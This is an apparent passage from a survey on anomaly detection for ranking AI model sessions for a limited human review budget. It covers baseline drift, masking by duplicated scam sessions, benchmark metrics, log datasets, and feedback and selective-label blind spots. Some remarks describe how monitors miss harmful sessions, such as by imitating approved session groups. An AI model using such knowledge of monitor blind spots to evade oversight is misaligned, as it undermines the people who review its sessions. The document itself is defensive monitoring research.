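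If an anomaly gets into MemStream's memory, similar anomalies could score low, enter the memory too and replace the normal records. MemStream limits this risk by admitting only records that score below a threshold and by comparing each new record with several neighbours in memory. Bhatia and colleagues tested both protections by placing one anomaly in the initial memory. With a loose threshold and scores based only on the nearest entry, AUC was 0.771. Giving three neighbours equal weight raised it to 0.888, and a stricter threshold raised it to between 0.933 and 0.967.

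Averaging works because a single bad entry in memory can be only one of the neighbours. If a harmful session lies 0.1 from a near-copy of itself in memory and 8 and 9 from the next two entries, its score is 0.1 when only the nearest entry counts and 5.7 when all three distances are averaged. Three near-copies in memory would bring the score back to about 0.1. Averaging also made detection worse on the other intrusion set, where no anomaly was planted. Giving any weight to the second and third neighbours lowered AUC there from 0.980 to 0.939 or less.

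### Remedies for drift and their costs

**Separate baselines** stop one group's change from affecting another's scores. If the company keeps a baseline for each model version, it compares each session only with others from the same version. AWS recommends building a baseline for each agent from two to four weeks of data, then updating it weekly if the agent is still under development and monthly or less often if it is stable.

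A new version has no history to build a baseline from on its first day, when a fault is perhaps most likely. If it takes the same dangerous shortcut in every session, its own baseline will also record the shortcut as normal. Likewise, a customer's baseline can make misuse look normal if that customer misuses the system. Small customers may also have too few sessions for a reliable baseline, since 50 a day give only 350 in a week. And if the team picked the strangest session from each of 1,000 customers, it would have 1,000 candidates for 200 review places. Scoring every session against both its own group and the whole fleet helps with some of these problems.

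With **drift alarms**, a program updates the baseline only when a test finds that behaviour has changed. In Li and colleagues' system, the program compares the recent reconstruction errors of each of several autoencoders with those in a reference window. A moderate difference raises a warning, and the program starts saving incoming records. A larger difference raises an alarm. If enough of the autoencoders raise alarms, the program updates the models and restarts the windows. If no alarm follows before the warning expires, the program discards the saved records.

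In a large service, statistical tests for changes in behaviour can be too sensitive. If the share of sessions that use web search rises from 10.0% to 10.1% between two days with a million sessions each, the difference is 2.4 standard errors, enough for a conventional test to call it significant. Those 1,000 extra sessions could come from a scam or from ordinary daily variation. A thief who works slowly would produce far too few sessions for the test to detect. Alarms therefore help most with large changes, and somebody still has to find the cause. AWS suggests plotting anomalies next to deployment dates, so that reviewers can see when a release may have caused a jump. A jump that doesn't coincide with a release deserves more attention.

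**Frozen reference sets** reveal gradual changes that rolling baselines come to include as normal. The team keeps a set of past sessions, ideally ones that reviewers have checked, and compares current traffic with it every week or month. The account that now sends 37 MB per session looks extreme compared with the reference set, even though it looks ordinary compared with last week. The set can't supply the daily list because, as AWS warns, a baseline frozen at deployment eventually flags every day as anomalous. It is better suited to comparing totals for each account or model version. The team also has to refresh the set occasionally, and any misuse that reviewers miss during a refresh becomes part of the new baseline.

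**Grouping duplicates** keeps repeated sessions from filling the limited places for review. The program groups near-identical sessions, and reviewers read one or two from each group, with a note of its size. The 1,000 scam sessions then take one place, as do the unusual customer's 100, and the new tool's 150,000 may take a few dozen. The program should also score a group higher if it grows suddenly, since 1,000 copies of a session that didn't appear yesterday are more suspicious than one copy. MStream scores sessions in a similar way. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes it as looking for groups of anomalous records, with constant time and memory for each update.

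Grouping can also help with masking if the program counts each group once in the baseline instead of counting every copy. Repetition then can't make the scam look normal, but it also can't do so for a legitimate template that a customer sends 50,000 times a day, so the team would need a list of groups that reviewers have approved. Approved groups can still contain harmful sessions. If reviewers read 60 random sessions from the new tool and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% are harmful, which still allows up to 7,500 a day. Someone who knows a group has been approved can also make a harmful session resemble it. Reading a few random members of approved groups each week, along with the members farthest from each group's centre, would make that harder.

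## Benchmark comparisons of detectors

A benchmark is a collection of data sets in which people have marked the anomalies, so researchers can run many detectors on the same records and compare what each one finds. These comparisons are usually fairer than those in papers that introduce a new detector, because the detector's inventors choose the data, the competing detectors and the settings. However, benchmark labels mostly mark faults and rare events rather than harm. Most benchmarks also report a single overall score for each detector, and a detector can score nearly perfectly even if it would put no harmful session in the top 200 it gives a review team.

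### What the usual scores measure

The most common overall score is AUC, the measure in the tests of half-space trees and MemStream. Its full name is the area under the ROC curve, which is the plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate that Axelsson used. For harmful and harmless sessions, it works out as

AUC = 1 − (the share of harmless sessions that rank above a harmful one, averaged over the harmful ones)

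Of the assistant's 1,000,000 sessions a day, 20 are harmful. Detector A ranks 10,000 harmless sessions above all 20 harmful ones. Detector B ranks 18 harmful sessions at the top of the list and the other two below 100,000 harmless ones. Each detector puts 200,000 of about 20 million harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, so their AUCs are equal.

| | AUC | Harmful sessions in the top 200 | Precision at 200 | Average precision |
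|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 0.001 |
| Detector B | 0.99 | 18 | 9% | 0.90 |

AUC depends very little on the part of the ranking that reviewers read. If a harmful session drops from 150th place to 10,150th, reviewers will no longer read it, but AUC falls by only 0.0005.

Average precision, in the last column, is closer to what a review team needs. It is the mean of the precision down to each harmful record in the ranked list. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) is nearly the same number. A random ranking scores about the base rate on either measure, but 0.5 on AUC.

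Average precision can still be higher for the detector that finds fewer harmful sessions among those a team reads. Suppose 20 sessions are harmful. Detector C ranks two of them first and second and the other 18 below 100,000th, while detector D ranks all 20 from 181st to 200th. C has an average precision of 0.10 and D only 0.05, but a team that reads the top 200 sessions finds all 20 harmful ones with D and only two with C.

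Log studies often report the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of a detector's alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on a cutoff and on the base rate. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal records has an F1 of about 0.9 if 10% of records are anomalies. The same detector has an F1 of 0.004 if one session in 50,000 is harmful. An F1 from a benchmark with many anomalies is therefore very weak evidence of how the detector would do on the assistant's logs.

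### No clear winner on tables of numbers

*ADBench* (2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 data sets, 47 existing and ten new. Every data set was a table in which each record is a row of numbers, like the event counts of a session. Among the detectors that learn without labels, none was statistically better than the others.

A detector can be much better than its rivals on one kind of data and worse on another, and these differences may cancel out over the benchmark's 57 varied data sets. Detectors with similar overall results are therefore not interchangeable, and a team with AI logs can't rely on a general ranking instead of testing detectors on its own records. That test needs labelled harmful sessions, and most teams have very few.

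Later benchmarks cover other kinds of data. Xiao and Fan tested detectors on text embeddings and found that simple ones did as well as neural ones. Another benchmark used data streams, where some detectors did better than others.

### Fixed and updating detectors on streams

Parrino and colleagues built a benchmark called StrAD to test whether detectors that keep updating do better than ones that stay fixed. It uses time series, which are repeated measurements of one system over time, such as heart recordings, spacecraft telemetry or readings from industrial sensors. The series come from 17 real data sets, with between 2 and 248 features on average. The researchers used 20 series to tune settings and 180 for the test.

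One benchmark compared 19 detectors that can train on the first stretch of a series and then stay fixed with 10 that update as they go. The fixed group included LOF, isolation forest, HBOS and several neural networks. The updating group included half-space trees, random cut forests, xStream, LODA and MemStream. No detector received labels, and the first stretch could contain anomalies, as an AI company's past logs would.

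The fixed detectors did better on average. To check whether this was only because they had so much training data, Parrino and colleagues shortened the initial training portion of the 142 series that were long enough.

| Share of the first stretch used | Mean AUC-PR, fixed | Mean AUC-PR, updating | Lead of the fixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
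| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

Only one updating detector, a nearest-neighbour method with a sliding window, ranked in the top half of the full ranking. Seven of the bottom ten were updating detectors. A fixed convolutional network ranked first. It predicts the next values from recent ones and uses its prediction error as the anomaly score.

Parrino and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that most updating detectors look for single odd points, but many anomalies in real time series are stretches of values that look ordinary individually. When they kept only the series with point anomalies, they found no significant difference among the four best detectors of each group. The second is that updating detectors have to be simple enough to update quickly, while some fixed ones are large networks that can learn subtler patterns.

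Both explanations concern the kind of model, not the updating. StrAD compares one set of algorithms with another, so it doesn't show whether a given detector would do better with its updates switched off. It is better evidence about the detectors available today than about whether a baseline should be updated. The papers on half-space trees and MemStream do compare the same detector with and without updates, and on some data sets updates helped a great deal.

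AUC-PR in these tests also counts each time point separately, so an anomaly that lasts 500 points counts 500 times, although a reviewer would need only one alert to find it. A detector that catches every short anomaly but misses a few long ones could score badly and still be useful to reviewers.

#### Results on series with drift

Updating should help when normal behaviour changes, so Parrino and colleagues also selected 75 series with strong drift. They cut each series into blocks as long as the training stretch and measured how much each feature's distribution differed between every pair of blocks. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed upper limit. A series qualified if even one feature changed a lot. In most of the data sets, drift affected less than a quarter of the features, so a fixed detector could often still rely on the rest.

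Most updating detectors lost less accuracy on these series than most fixed ones, but the highest-scoring detectors were still mostly fixed. How the four best detectors in each group compare depends on the kind of drift.

| Drift in the series | A similar change in an AI service | Four best fixed against four best updating |
|---|---|---|
| Change point | A new model version | Almost equal |
| Periodic | Invoices at the end of each month | Almost equal |
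| Random walk | Changes with no clear pattern | Almost equal |
| Continuous | Users slowly learning to ask for more | Fixed ahead, by half as much as without drift |

Among the best detectors, the fixed ones kept a lead only when the drift was slow and steady, which doesn't establish that they do better under drift in general. Parrino and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the shape of a pattern rather than its absolute level, so they still recognize it after the level has shifted. A fixed score built on raw levels, such as the megabytes a session sends, wouldn't have that protection.

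These results don't contradict the earlier example in which an update filled the whole review list, because an average over many series could easily hide one team's week of useless lists.

#### Masking and speed

The researchers also ran the 19 fixed detectors with access to each whole series. LOF and nearest-neighbour distance did worse than when they could use only the first stretch and a recent window. In a whole series, similar anomalies mask one another, as the copies of a scam did. Isolation forest did better with the whole series, because the first stretch alone soon stopped reflecting normal behaviour. A team that scores sessions by neighbour distance might therefore get better results by comparing them with a separate baseline than with the rest of the day's traffic.

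Speed would seldom determine which detector to use for a daily list. Among the detectors with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, the convolutional network was the slowest, and it scored 770 data points a second on average. A million sessions a day, scored once each, is about 12 a second. If the detector had to score every event, and sessions averaged 100 events, the load would be about 1,160 a second, and the team would need a second copy of the network or a faster method.

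#### Which AI logs resemble these series

StrAD's data look most like the totals an AI company can compute from its logs, such as tool calls per minute for one account or refusals per hour for one model version. These are regular measurements of a single system, and an attack or a fault might show up in them as a stretch of unusual values. A team could reasonably try a fixed forecasting model on such totals before building one that updates.

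A list of sessions from unrelated users differs from a time series because one session doesn't help to predict the next. An embedding of 768 numbers also has three times as many features as the widest dataset in StrAD.

### Computer logs and their easy anomalies

Logs from ordinary computers are closer to AI logs, since both record events as text. Researchers have tested log detectors on the same few public data sets for years. HDFS comes from the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores large files in blocks across many machines. A session in HDFS is everything logged about one block, and its label shows whether something failed. BGL comes from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer and has alert labels on individual lines. Thunderbird and Spirit are logs from two other supercomputers.

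Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured how repetitive two of these logs are.

| | HDFS | BGL |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 575,061 block sessions | 47,479 windows of 100 lines |
| Share that are anomalies | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| Log templates | 29 | 2,746 |
| Distinct sets of event counts | 589 | 6,280 |
| Records whose event counts match another record's | 99.96% | 88.9% |

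HDFS contains only 589 different sets of event counts, and 98% of its sessions have the same events in the same order as another session. An agent that chooses its own steps would hardly ever produce logs this uniform.

Many recent log anomaly detectors use neural networks to look for events in an unusual order. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) question whether the data sets used to test these detectors are suitable. They analysed six public data sets, including HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird, and found that most of the anomalies have no direct connection with the order of events, and that simple techniques were enough to achieve high detection rates.

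*A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) found that the vast majority of anomalies in Thunderbird, Spirit and BGL are "template anomalies", which can be identified from the type of message alone. These were the easiest kind for all five detectors in the study, including DeepLog and isolation forest. BGL also has many contextual anomalies, and the neural detectors did clearly better than the older methods on those. Neural detectors can therefore still be useful, but a high score on these logs mostly reflects how well a detector spots message types that indicate a fault.

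Few harmful AI sessions would contain a message like that. For example, when an agent reads a payroll file it has no reason to open, the tool returns the file and logs a success. Also, nobody was trying to hide the failures in HDFS, whereas a person who steals data might try to make the activity look normal.

*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) shows that normal and anomalous lines in BGL can have the same template. A detector that receives only templates can't tell these lines apart.

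### How the split between training and test data changes the result

Xiao and colleagues tested how much benchmark scores depend on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Researchers usually split it at random. On HDFS, this gives 99.95% of test sessions the same event counts as at least one training session, so a detector can score well by memorizing the training data.

The researchers also tried a harder train-test split for each log. On HDFS, they kept all sessions with identical event counts on the same side of the split, so every pattern in the test set was new. On BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the remaining 30%, which is how a detector works in practice. The table gives the average precision of four of their six detectors.

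| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Event counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words in the templates, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

(Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees.) On BGL's later period, a random ranking would score about 0.10.

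The detectors' ranking changes along with their scores. Logistic regression on event counts ranks last of these four on HDFS with a random split, but first when the test patterns are new. Results on new patterns also varied widely depending on which patterns were in the test, so the gaps between detectors there are uncertain.

All of these detectors are classifiers trained on labelled anomalies, so their results don't show how much the performance of a detector that scores anomalies without labels would drop under the harder tests. It might drop less, since such a detector has no known anomalies to memorize. But the logs themselves are repetitive, which makes a test on randomly split logs easier for any detector that learns from past records.

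F1 sometimes fell much further than average precision. On HDFS, the F1 of XGBoost with template words fell from 0.998 to 0.318, while its average precision was still 0.624. The researchers had set the alarm cutoff on separate validation data, and it evidently worked poorly on the new patterns even where the ranking remained useful.

#### Events that the training data never contained

BGL's log messages change over time, much as a service's do between software versions. Of its 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appear in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous windows in that period contain at least one of them. A detector based on template counts or order can treat these templates only as "unknown". A detector that uses the words in a template can often match a new message to a similar earlier one, which may be why it did best on the later period. However, 418 of the new templates contained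 no word in its vocabulary when they first appeared.

When Xiao and colleagues gave the word-based detector all the templates in advance, without their labels, its average precision rose from 0.676 to 0.796. Studies that build their vocabulary from the complete log before splitting it into training and test sets give their detectors the same advantage, which no deployed detector can have.

The ranking of detectors also depended on the test period. When trained on the first half of BGL and tested on the next tenth, XGBoost on plain event counts scored 0.902 and the word-based version scored 0.838. The word-based version scored higher on each of the following three tenths, with 0.776 against 0.332 on the last, so a team that chose its detector from the first test would have had worse results on the other three. *Try with Simpler* (2023), which also uses earlier logs for training and later ones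 for testing, likewise reports log events that did not appear in training, especially in BGL and Spirit because those logs cover longer periods.

The hardest test was applying a detector to a different system from the one it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues trained a word-based detector on HDFS and applied it to BGL, where it recognized none of the words in 91.7% of the templates. Its average precision was 0.191, rising to 0.325 when unlabelled BGL templates were available during preparation.

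They also reported how many anomalies reviewers would find if they could read only a small share of the logs, which is rare in this literature. Reading the top 1% of BGL windows from the better-prepared version would find 4.4% of the anomalies. Anomalies are so common in BGL that the top 1% could contain at most 9.9% of them. In the reverse direction, from BGL to HDFS, the top 1% contained 6.8% of the anomalies, out of a possible 34%. For the assistant with a million sessions a day, 1% would be 10,000 sessions, 50 times what its reviewers can read.

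### Language models as log detectors

*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software logs. About two thirds of the work is on anomaly detection and parsing, which turns raw lines into templates. Language models seem well suited to changing logs because they can interpret unfamiliar messages, but the review still lists changing logs and rare events among the open problems.

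Cost is one obstacle to using language models on every record. *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by splitting each log sequence into short pieces according to the component, the action and its outcome. In a login system, for example, opening a session and checking a password would be separate pieces. The program compares each piece with patterns from normal operation, sends only unfamiliar ones to a language model, and stores the model's answers for reuse.

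This raised F1 to 92.8%, from 82.8% for earlier methods, on three public data sets and one from the technology company ByteDance. The program used the language model on only 1.1% to 3.3% of the test data. Much of the gain may come from the splitting, because a simple detector's F1 rose from 42.5% to 88.0% when it worked on the pieces instead of the whole sequence.

At the same rate, the assistant would need a language model for 11,000 to 33,000 of its million daily sessions. The real number would probably be much higher, because the low rate depends on most pieces being familiar. Splitting long sessions into tasks still looks promising for agents, since it also keeps 300 ordinary steps from hiding three suspicious ones.

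Peng and colleagues instead give the model examples. Their program first uses a short prompt to filter out lines that the model confidently classifies as normal. For the others, it looks up similar past lines, with their labels and a brief explanation of each label, and adds them to the prompt. They report better detection than five other methods on four log data sets. The method requires no model training, but it does need labelled anomalies, and teams reviewing AI logs turn to anomaly scores because they lack those labels.

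#### A small test against random cut forest

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared language models with a commonly used anomaly detector. They staged 75 login scenarios on a small test network, some normal, some borderline and some clearly suspicious. OpenSearch, an open-source search and monitoring system, scored the scenarios with a random cut forest. Wazuh, a security monitor, applied fixed rules. The best of the three language models was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards.

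The published percentages correspond to 51 anomalous scenarios and 24 normal ones, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Anomalies missed, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 | 89.3% |
| Wazuh rules | 35 | 1 | 52.0% |
| OpenSearch random cut forest | 38 | 0 | 49.3% |

Llama's advantage was largest on the 20 borderline anomalies, such as slow or unusually regular login attempts. It caught 16 of them, while the rules caught 4 and the random cut forest caught 3. No single count is extreme in these cases, so a detector that tracks totals over time has little signal to detect.

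Accuracy is a poor guide here because 68% of the scenarios were anomalies, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten both Wazuh and OpenSearch. The methods also had different information. Llama received a description of each scenario, seven signs to look for and a severity scale, so it worked as a judge model with a definition of suspicious behaviour. The random cut forest only checked for departures from earlier activity, so its 38 misses partly reflect how many suspicious logins aren't statistically unusual.

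For a large service, the false alarms matter more than the accuracy. The model wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, or 8.3%, which would mean about 83,000 false alarms a day among a million harmless sessions. With only 24 scenarios, the true rate is very uncertain (the 95% range is roughly 1% to 27%), but even 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. The model's six-point severity scale wouldn't narrow these down to 200, because thousands of sessions would share the same rating.

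## Studies with a fixed number of human reviews

Another group of studies, mostly on computer security and card fraud, fixes the number of records that people can check each day and counts what those checks would find. Some also use the reviewers' answers to improve the next day's list. These studies are closer to reading AI logs than benchmarks are, although most only simulate the reviewers.

### Insider threats and a daily budget

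In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) looked for employees who misuse their access, for example by stealing files. They used CERT, a synthetic data set that simulates the computer activity of 4,000 employees over 516 days, with five kinds of attack that experts added by hand. Each record contains 408 counts of one employee's activity on one day, such as the number of files copied from a removable drive between noon and 6 p.m.

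A neural network learns from the records as they arrive and gives high anomaly scores to those it reconstructs badly. The simulated reviewers receive the *k* highest-scoring records each day. The researchers chose recall as their measure because attacks are rare, a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and a team can't save unused reviews for the next day.

The test period covered the last 98 days and contained 20 attack records. At a budget of 250 records a day, the best network found 90% of the attack records. At 425 a day, two networks and an isolation forest each found all 20. The isolation forest did nearly as well as the networks across the range of budgets.

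A budget of 250 records was about 6.5% of each day's total. For an assistant with 1,000,000 daily sessions, the same share would be 65,000 sessions, but its reviewers can read only 200. On average, attack events scored higher than about 95.5% of the data, and a session at that position among a million would have roughly 45,000 others above it. The study therefore shows that anomaly scores can remove most of the harmless records, but it doesn't show that they can put an attack in the top 0.02%, the share these reviewers can read.

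The reviewers' workload was also large for what they found. A team with a budget of 250 records a day would have read about 17,500 records over the 70 weekdays studied to find 18 attack records. The 90% figure is also uncertain because there were only 20 attack records. Even if those records were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

The simulated employees may be more predictable than real ones. Adding each person's role and department to the network's input made its results slightly worse, and a network that kept information from earlier days did no better than one that didn't. Tuor and colleagues suspected that the data were too simple for this information to help. They also assumed that an analyst who sees an attack always recognises it.

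*ADSAGE* (2020) uses the same kind of measure but defines it more precisely, as the share of each day's malicious users that reviewers find, averaged over the days that had any malicious users. Suppose reviewers find one of ten malicious users on Monday and the only one on Tuesday. Their average daily recall is 55%, but their overall recall is only 18%, because they found two of 11 users. A team that reports recall at *k* should state whether it means the daily average or the overall share, especially if misuse comes in bursts.

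### AI² learns from each day's labels

*AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that trains on analysts' labels for the records it lists for review. Each day, it computes 24 features for each user of a website. Three detectors score the users, and the system converts their scores to probabilities and averages them. An analyst marks each user on the day's list as normal or as a particular type of attack, and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trains on all the labels so far. From then on, half of the list comes from the anomaly scores and half from the classifier.

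The researchers simulated 12 weeks of this routine on 3.6 billion lines of real logs from a large web platform. They could link 318 reported attacks to individual users. Attacks on such platforms include account takeovers, new accounts that use stolen cards, and abuse of promotional codes.

| Users reviewed per day | Attacks found by anomaly scores alone | Attacks found by AI² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 143 |
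| 200 | 71 | 190 |
| 500 | 142 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 273 |

The paper gives the totals for 100 reviews a day, and the other totals are calculated from its weekly detection rates. Labels helped most when there were few daily reviews. With 100 reviews a day, AI² found more than three times as many attacks as anomaly scores alone, but with 1,000 it found only 20% more. When the classifier started with 28 days of past labels, AI² found 211 attacks with 100 reviews a day.

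The paper's summary reports a larger gain, with 86.8% of attacks detected using AI² and 7.9% using anomaly scores alone, at 200 reviews a day. Those figures cover only the last week, when reviewers found 33 of 38 attacks using AI² and three using anomaly scores. That week was one of the worst for anomaly scores. Over all 12 weeks, AI² found 2.7 times as many attacks with the same number of daily reviews. In each of weeks 2 and 3, it found one fewer than reviewers found using anomaly scores alone, perhaps because half of its list came from a classifier with few examples of attacks.

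The comparison may also understate how well anomaly scores can work, because averaging the three detectors' scores can hide a user who scores high on only one.

AI² had an easier task than a team that reads AI logs. Its false-alarm rate of 4.4% at 200 reviews a day implies that each day's ranking covered only about 4,500 of the platform's hundreds of thousands of users, so reviewers could review more than 4% of those ranked. The researchers also counted unreported attacks as legitimate activity, though they acknowledge that some attacks probably went unreported. The detection rates therefore apply only to attacks that somebody had already noticed by other means.

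### Card fraud and labels that arrive late

Banks have long worked with a fixed number of human reviews. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how a real fraud detection system works and tests a classifier on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent.

Each day, the classifier ranks the payments, and investigators check the cards used for the *k* most suspicious ones. They phone each cardholder, label the payments as genuine or fraudulent, and usually check the card's other recent payments too. Any other payment has no label until the cardholder disputes it. If there is no dispute within a set time, such as a month, the system records the payment as genuine.

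The researchers measure precision by card, because ten fraudulent payments on one card need only one phone call. They also correct for days with few frauds. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators find 40 of them by checking 100 cards, precision is 40%. The highest possible precision is 50%, so the corrected value is 80%. The same correction would help a team that reviews 200 sessions when only 20 are harmful, because its precision can't exceed 10%.

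The investigators' labels are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious, while the later labels cover nearly all payments but may describe last month's fraud. If a team trains one classifier on both, the later labels greatly outnumber the investigators'. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) got better results by training a separate classifier on each kind and combining their outputs. The later paper also tested a standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to labelled payments that resemble ordinary traffic, but it didn't work on the investigators' labels.

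*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay at a real company. Of the cards with fraud, 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) estimates that in other fields, six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

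Drift alarms can make detectors worse when labels arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) simulated malware detectors that updated as labels arrived, with and without a drift alarm. The alarm improved detection a lot when labels arrived immediately. But when labels were late, detectors with the alarm caught less malware than those without it, because by the time the alarm went off they were learning from outdated examples.

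AI companies have a harder problem than banks because they never receive most of their late labels. A cardholder can recognise a payment that somebody else made, but a person who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether an AI system wrote it, let alone which company's. Some labels come from complaints, police requests or customers who notice deleted files, but a month without a report is much weaker evidence that a session was harmless than that a payment was genuine.

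Missing labels can also make a good detector look bad. A fraud detector in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) flagged 466 accounts, of which only 81 were known fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%. The researchers then checked 20 of the other 385, found signs of fraud in all 20, and estimated that the true precision was at least 87%. A team could similarly reject a useful detector if it counts every flagged session without a confirmed victim as a false alarm.

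### How feedback changes the weights

Instead of training a classifier, a program can keep the anomaly detectors and use labels to change how much each one counts. Das, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, start from a weighted sum:

score(*x*) = *w*₁*z*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*z*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ(*x*)

Here *z*ⱼ is the score from detector *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and *m* is the number of detectors. The procedure repeats five steps until the reviewers have used up their budget:

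1. The program scores every session, giving all detectors equal weight at first.
2. It shows the reviewer the highest-scoring session that nobody has read.
3. The reviewer labels the session.
4. The program changes the weights so that sessions labelled harmful score higher and sessions labelled harmless score lower.
5. It scores the remaining sessions again with the new weights.

Das and colleagues give the example of a network monitor that counts logins outside office hours. When staff start working from home, these logins become normal and the monitor produces false alarms. Suppose an AI company has similar detectors for activity at night, the amount of data sent and unfamiliar addresses. A simplified version of the fourth step multiplies a session's scores by 0.3, then subtracts the results from the weights if the session was harmless or adds them if it was harmful.

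| Session | Data sent | New addresses | Night activity | Total at first | After A is labelled harmless | After B is labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.20 | Read | Read |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.10 | 1.05 | Read |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

With equal weights, C ranks above D. Labelling A harmless reduces the weight of night activity from 1 to 0.73, which puts D ahead of C. Labelling B harmful raises the other two weights to 1.12 and widens D's lead. The reviewer hasn't read C or D, but their order now reflects what the reviewer considers harmful as well as how unusual each session is.

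The version for isolation forests gives each leaf of each tree its own weight. A leaf is a final box that the random cuts create, and a forest of 100 trees usually has between 4,000 and 7,000 leaves. Each session falls in one leaf per tree, so one label changes about 100 weights and the scores of all other sessions in those leaves. Leaves that hold strange sessions are usually large because they take few cuts to create, so a label on a strange session affects many others. Half-space trees cut to a fixed depth, so their boxes are smaller and each label affects fewer sessions.

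Reading the highest-scoring session first might seem a poor way to learn, since the program already expects it to be anomalous. Das and colleagues argue that it is efficient as long as equal weights are roughly right to begin with. Such a session is more likely than others to be a real anomaly, and it also lies near the boundary between anomalies and normal records, so even a false alarm shows where the boundary should be. Their analysis uses a standard formula for how many labels a reviewer needs in order to see at least one real case with probability 1 − δ:

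labels needed ≥ (1/*p*) × log(1/δ)

If 9% of the sessions on the list are harmful, a team that labels 34 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful example. If only 0.1% are harmful, the team needs about 3,000 labels for the same chance, which takes 15 days at 200 labels a day. Feedback therefore improves the list much faster when a larger share of its sessions are harmful.

The highest-scoring records can be mostly copies of one scam, and reviewing the 50th copy barely improves the program. Das and colleagues offer an alternative that starts with a longer list of high-scoring records and picks those with the fewest boxes in common, so reviewers see more kinds of anomaly.

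On benchmark data, detectors that received feedback found significantly more anomalies than the same kind of detector without it. However, the method assumes that the analyst can label any record correctly. If a reviewer mistakes a harmful session for a harmless one, the detector also lowers the scores of similar sessions.

Reviewers can also correct a system by editing its rules. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an industrial loom. The detectors tended to raise false alarms when the loom was idle, so a rule now suppresses alerts at those times. Experts also removed or refined other rules that the program had derived from the scores. The test covered one machine and three faults, with no limit on review time. The idle-time rule would also hide any fault that occurs while the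 loom is idle.

### Blind spots and random audits

A system that learns only from the sessions people read can get worse at finding harmful sessions they don't read. Suppose that 12 of the 20 harmful sessions each day look strange and reach the review list, while the other eight look like ordinary work and never do. After 30 days, the team has 360 examples of strange harmful sessions and none of ordinary-looking ones. If it treats unread sessions as harmless, 240 harmful sessions enter the training data with the wrong label, and the classifier learns to rank similar ones lower. The team would calculate a recall of 100% from its own labels, although the true figure is 60%.

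Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a model's own decisions determine which records receive labels. This biases estimates of the model's performance, and waiting longer doesn't correct the bias. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay, where labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model or the label's value, and the estimate is only out of date.

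Default labels can make the bias worse. The detector in Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, treats a flagged anomaly as a false alarm in retraining unless an expert confirms it. When an expert labels one part of the monitored system, the detector treats its predictions for the other parts as correct. The researchers chose the first rule to reduce alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alarms stop paying attention to them. But the rule would also count alerts that nobody had time to read as false alarms, and retraining on those labels could make the detector less likely to flag similar events.

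Das and colleagues illustrate the narrowing on a small artificial data set. Before any feedback, the boxes with the highest scores lay all around the edge of the data. After 35 labels, they were clustered around the anomalies the analyst had confirmed. The researchers note that undetected anomalies are likely to lie outside the boxes that describe the confirmed ones. AI² partly avoids this problem by choosing half of its list by anomaly score, which can still find new misuse if it looks strange, but neither half would find the eight ordinary-looking sessions.

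A random audit can find them because it doesn't depend on the scores, but it tends to take longer when they are rare.

| Harmful sessions that never reach the list, per day | Average wait for the first, 20 random reviews a day | Average wait, 100 random reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
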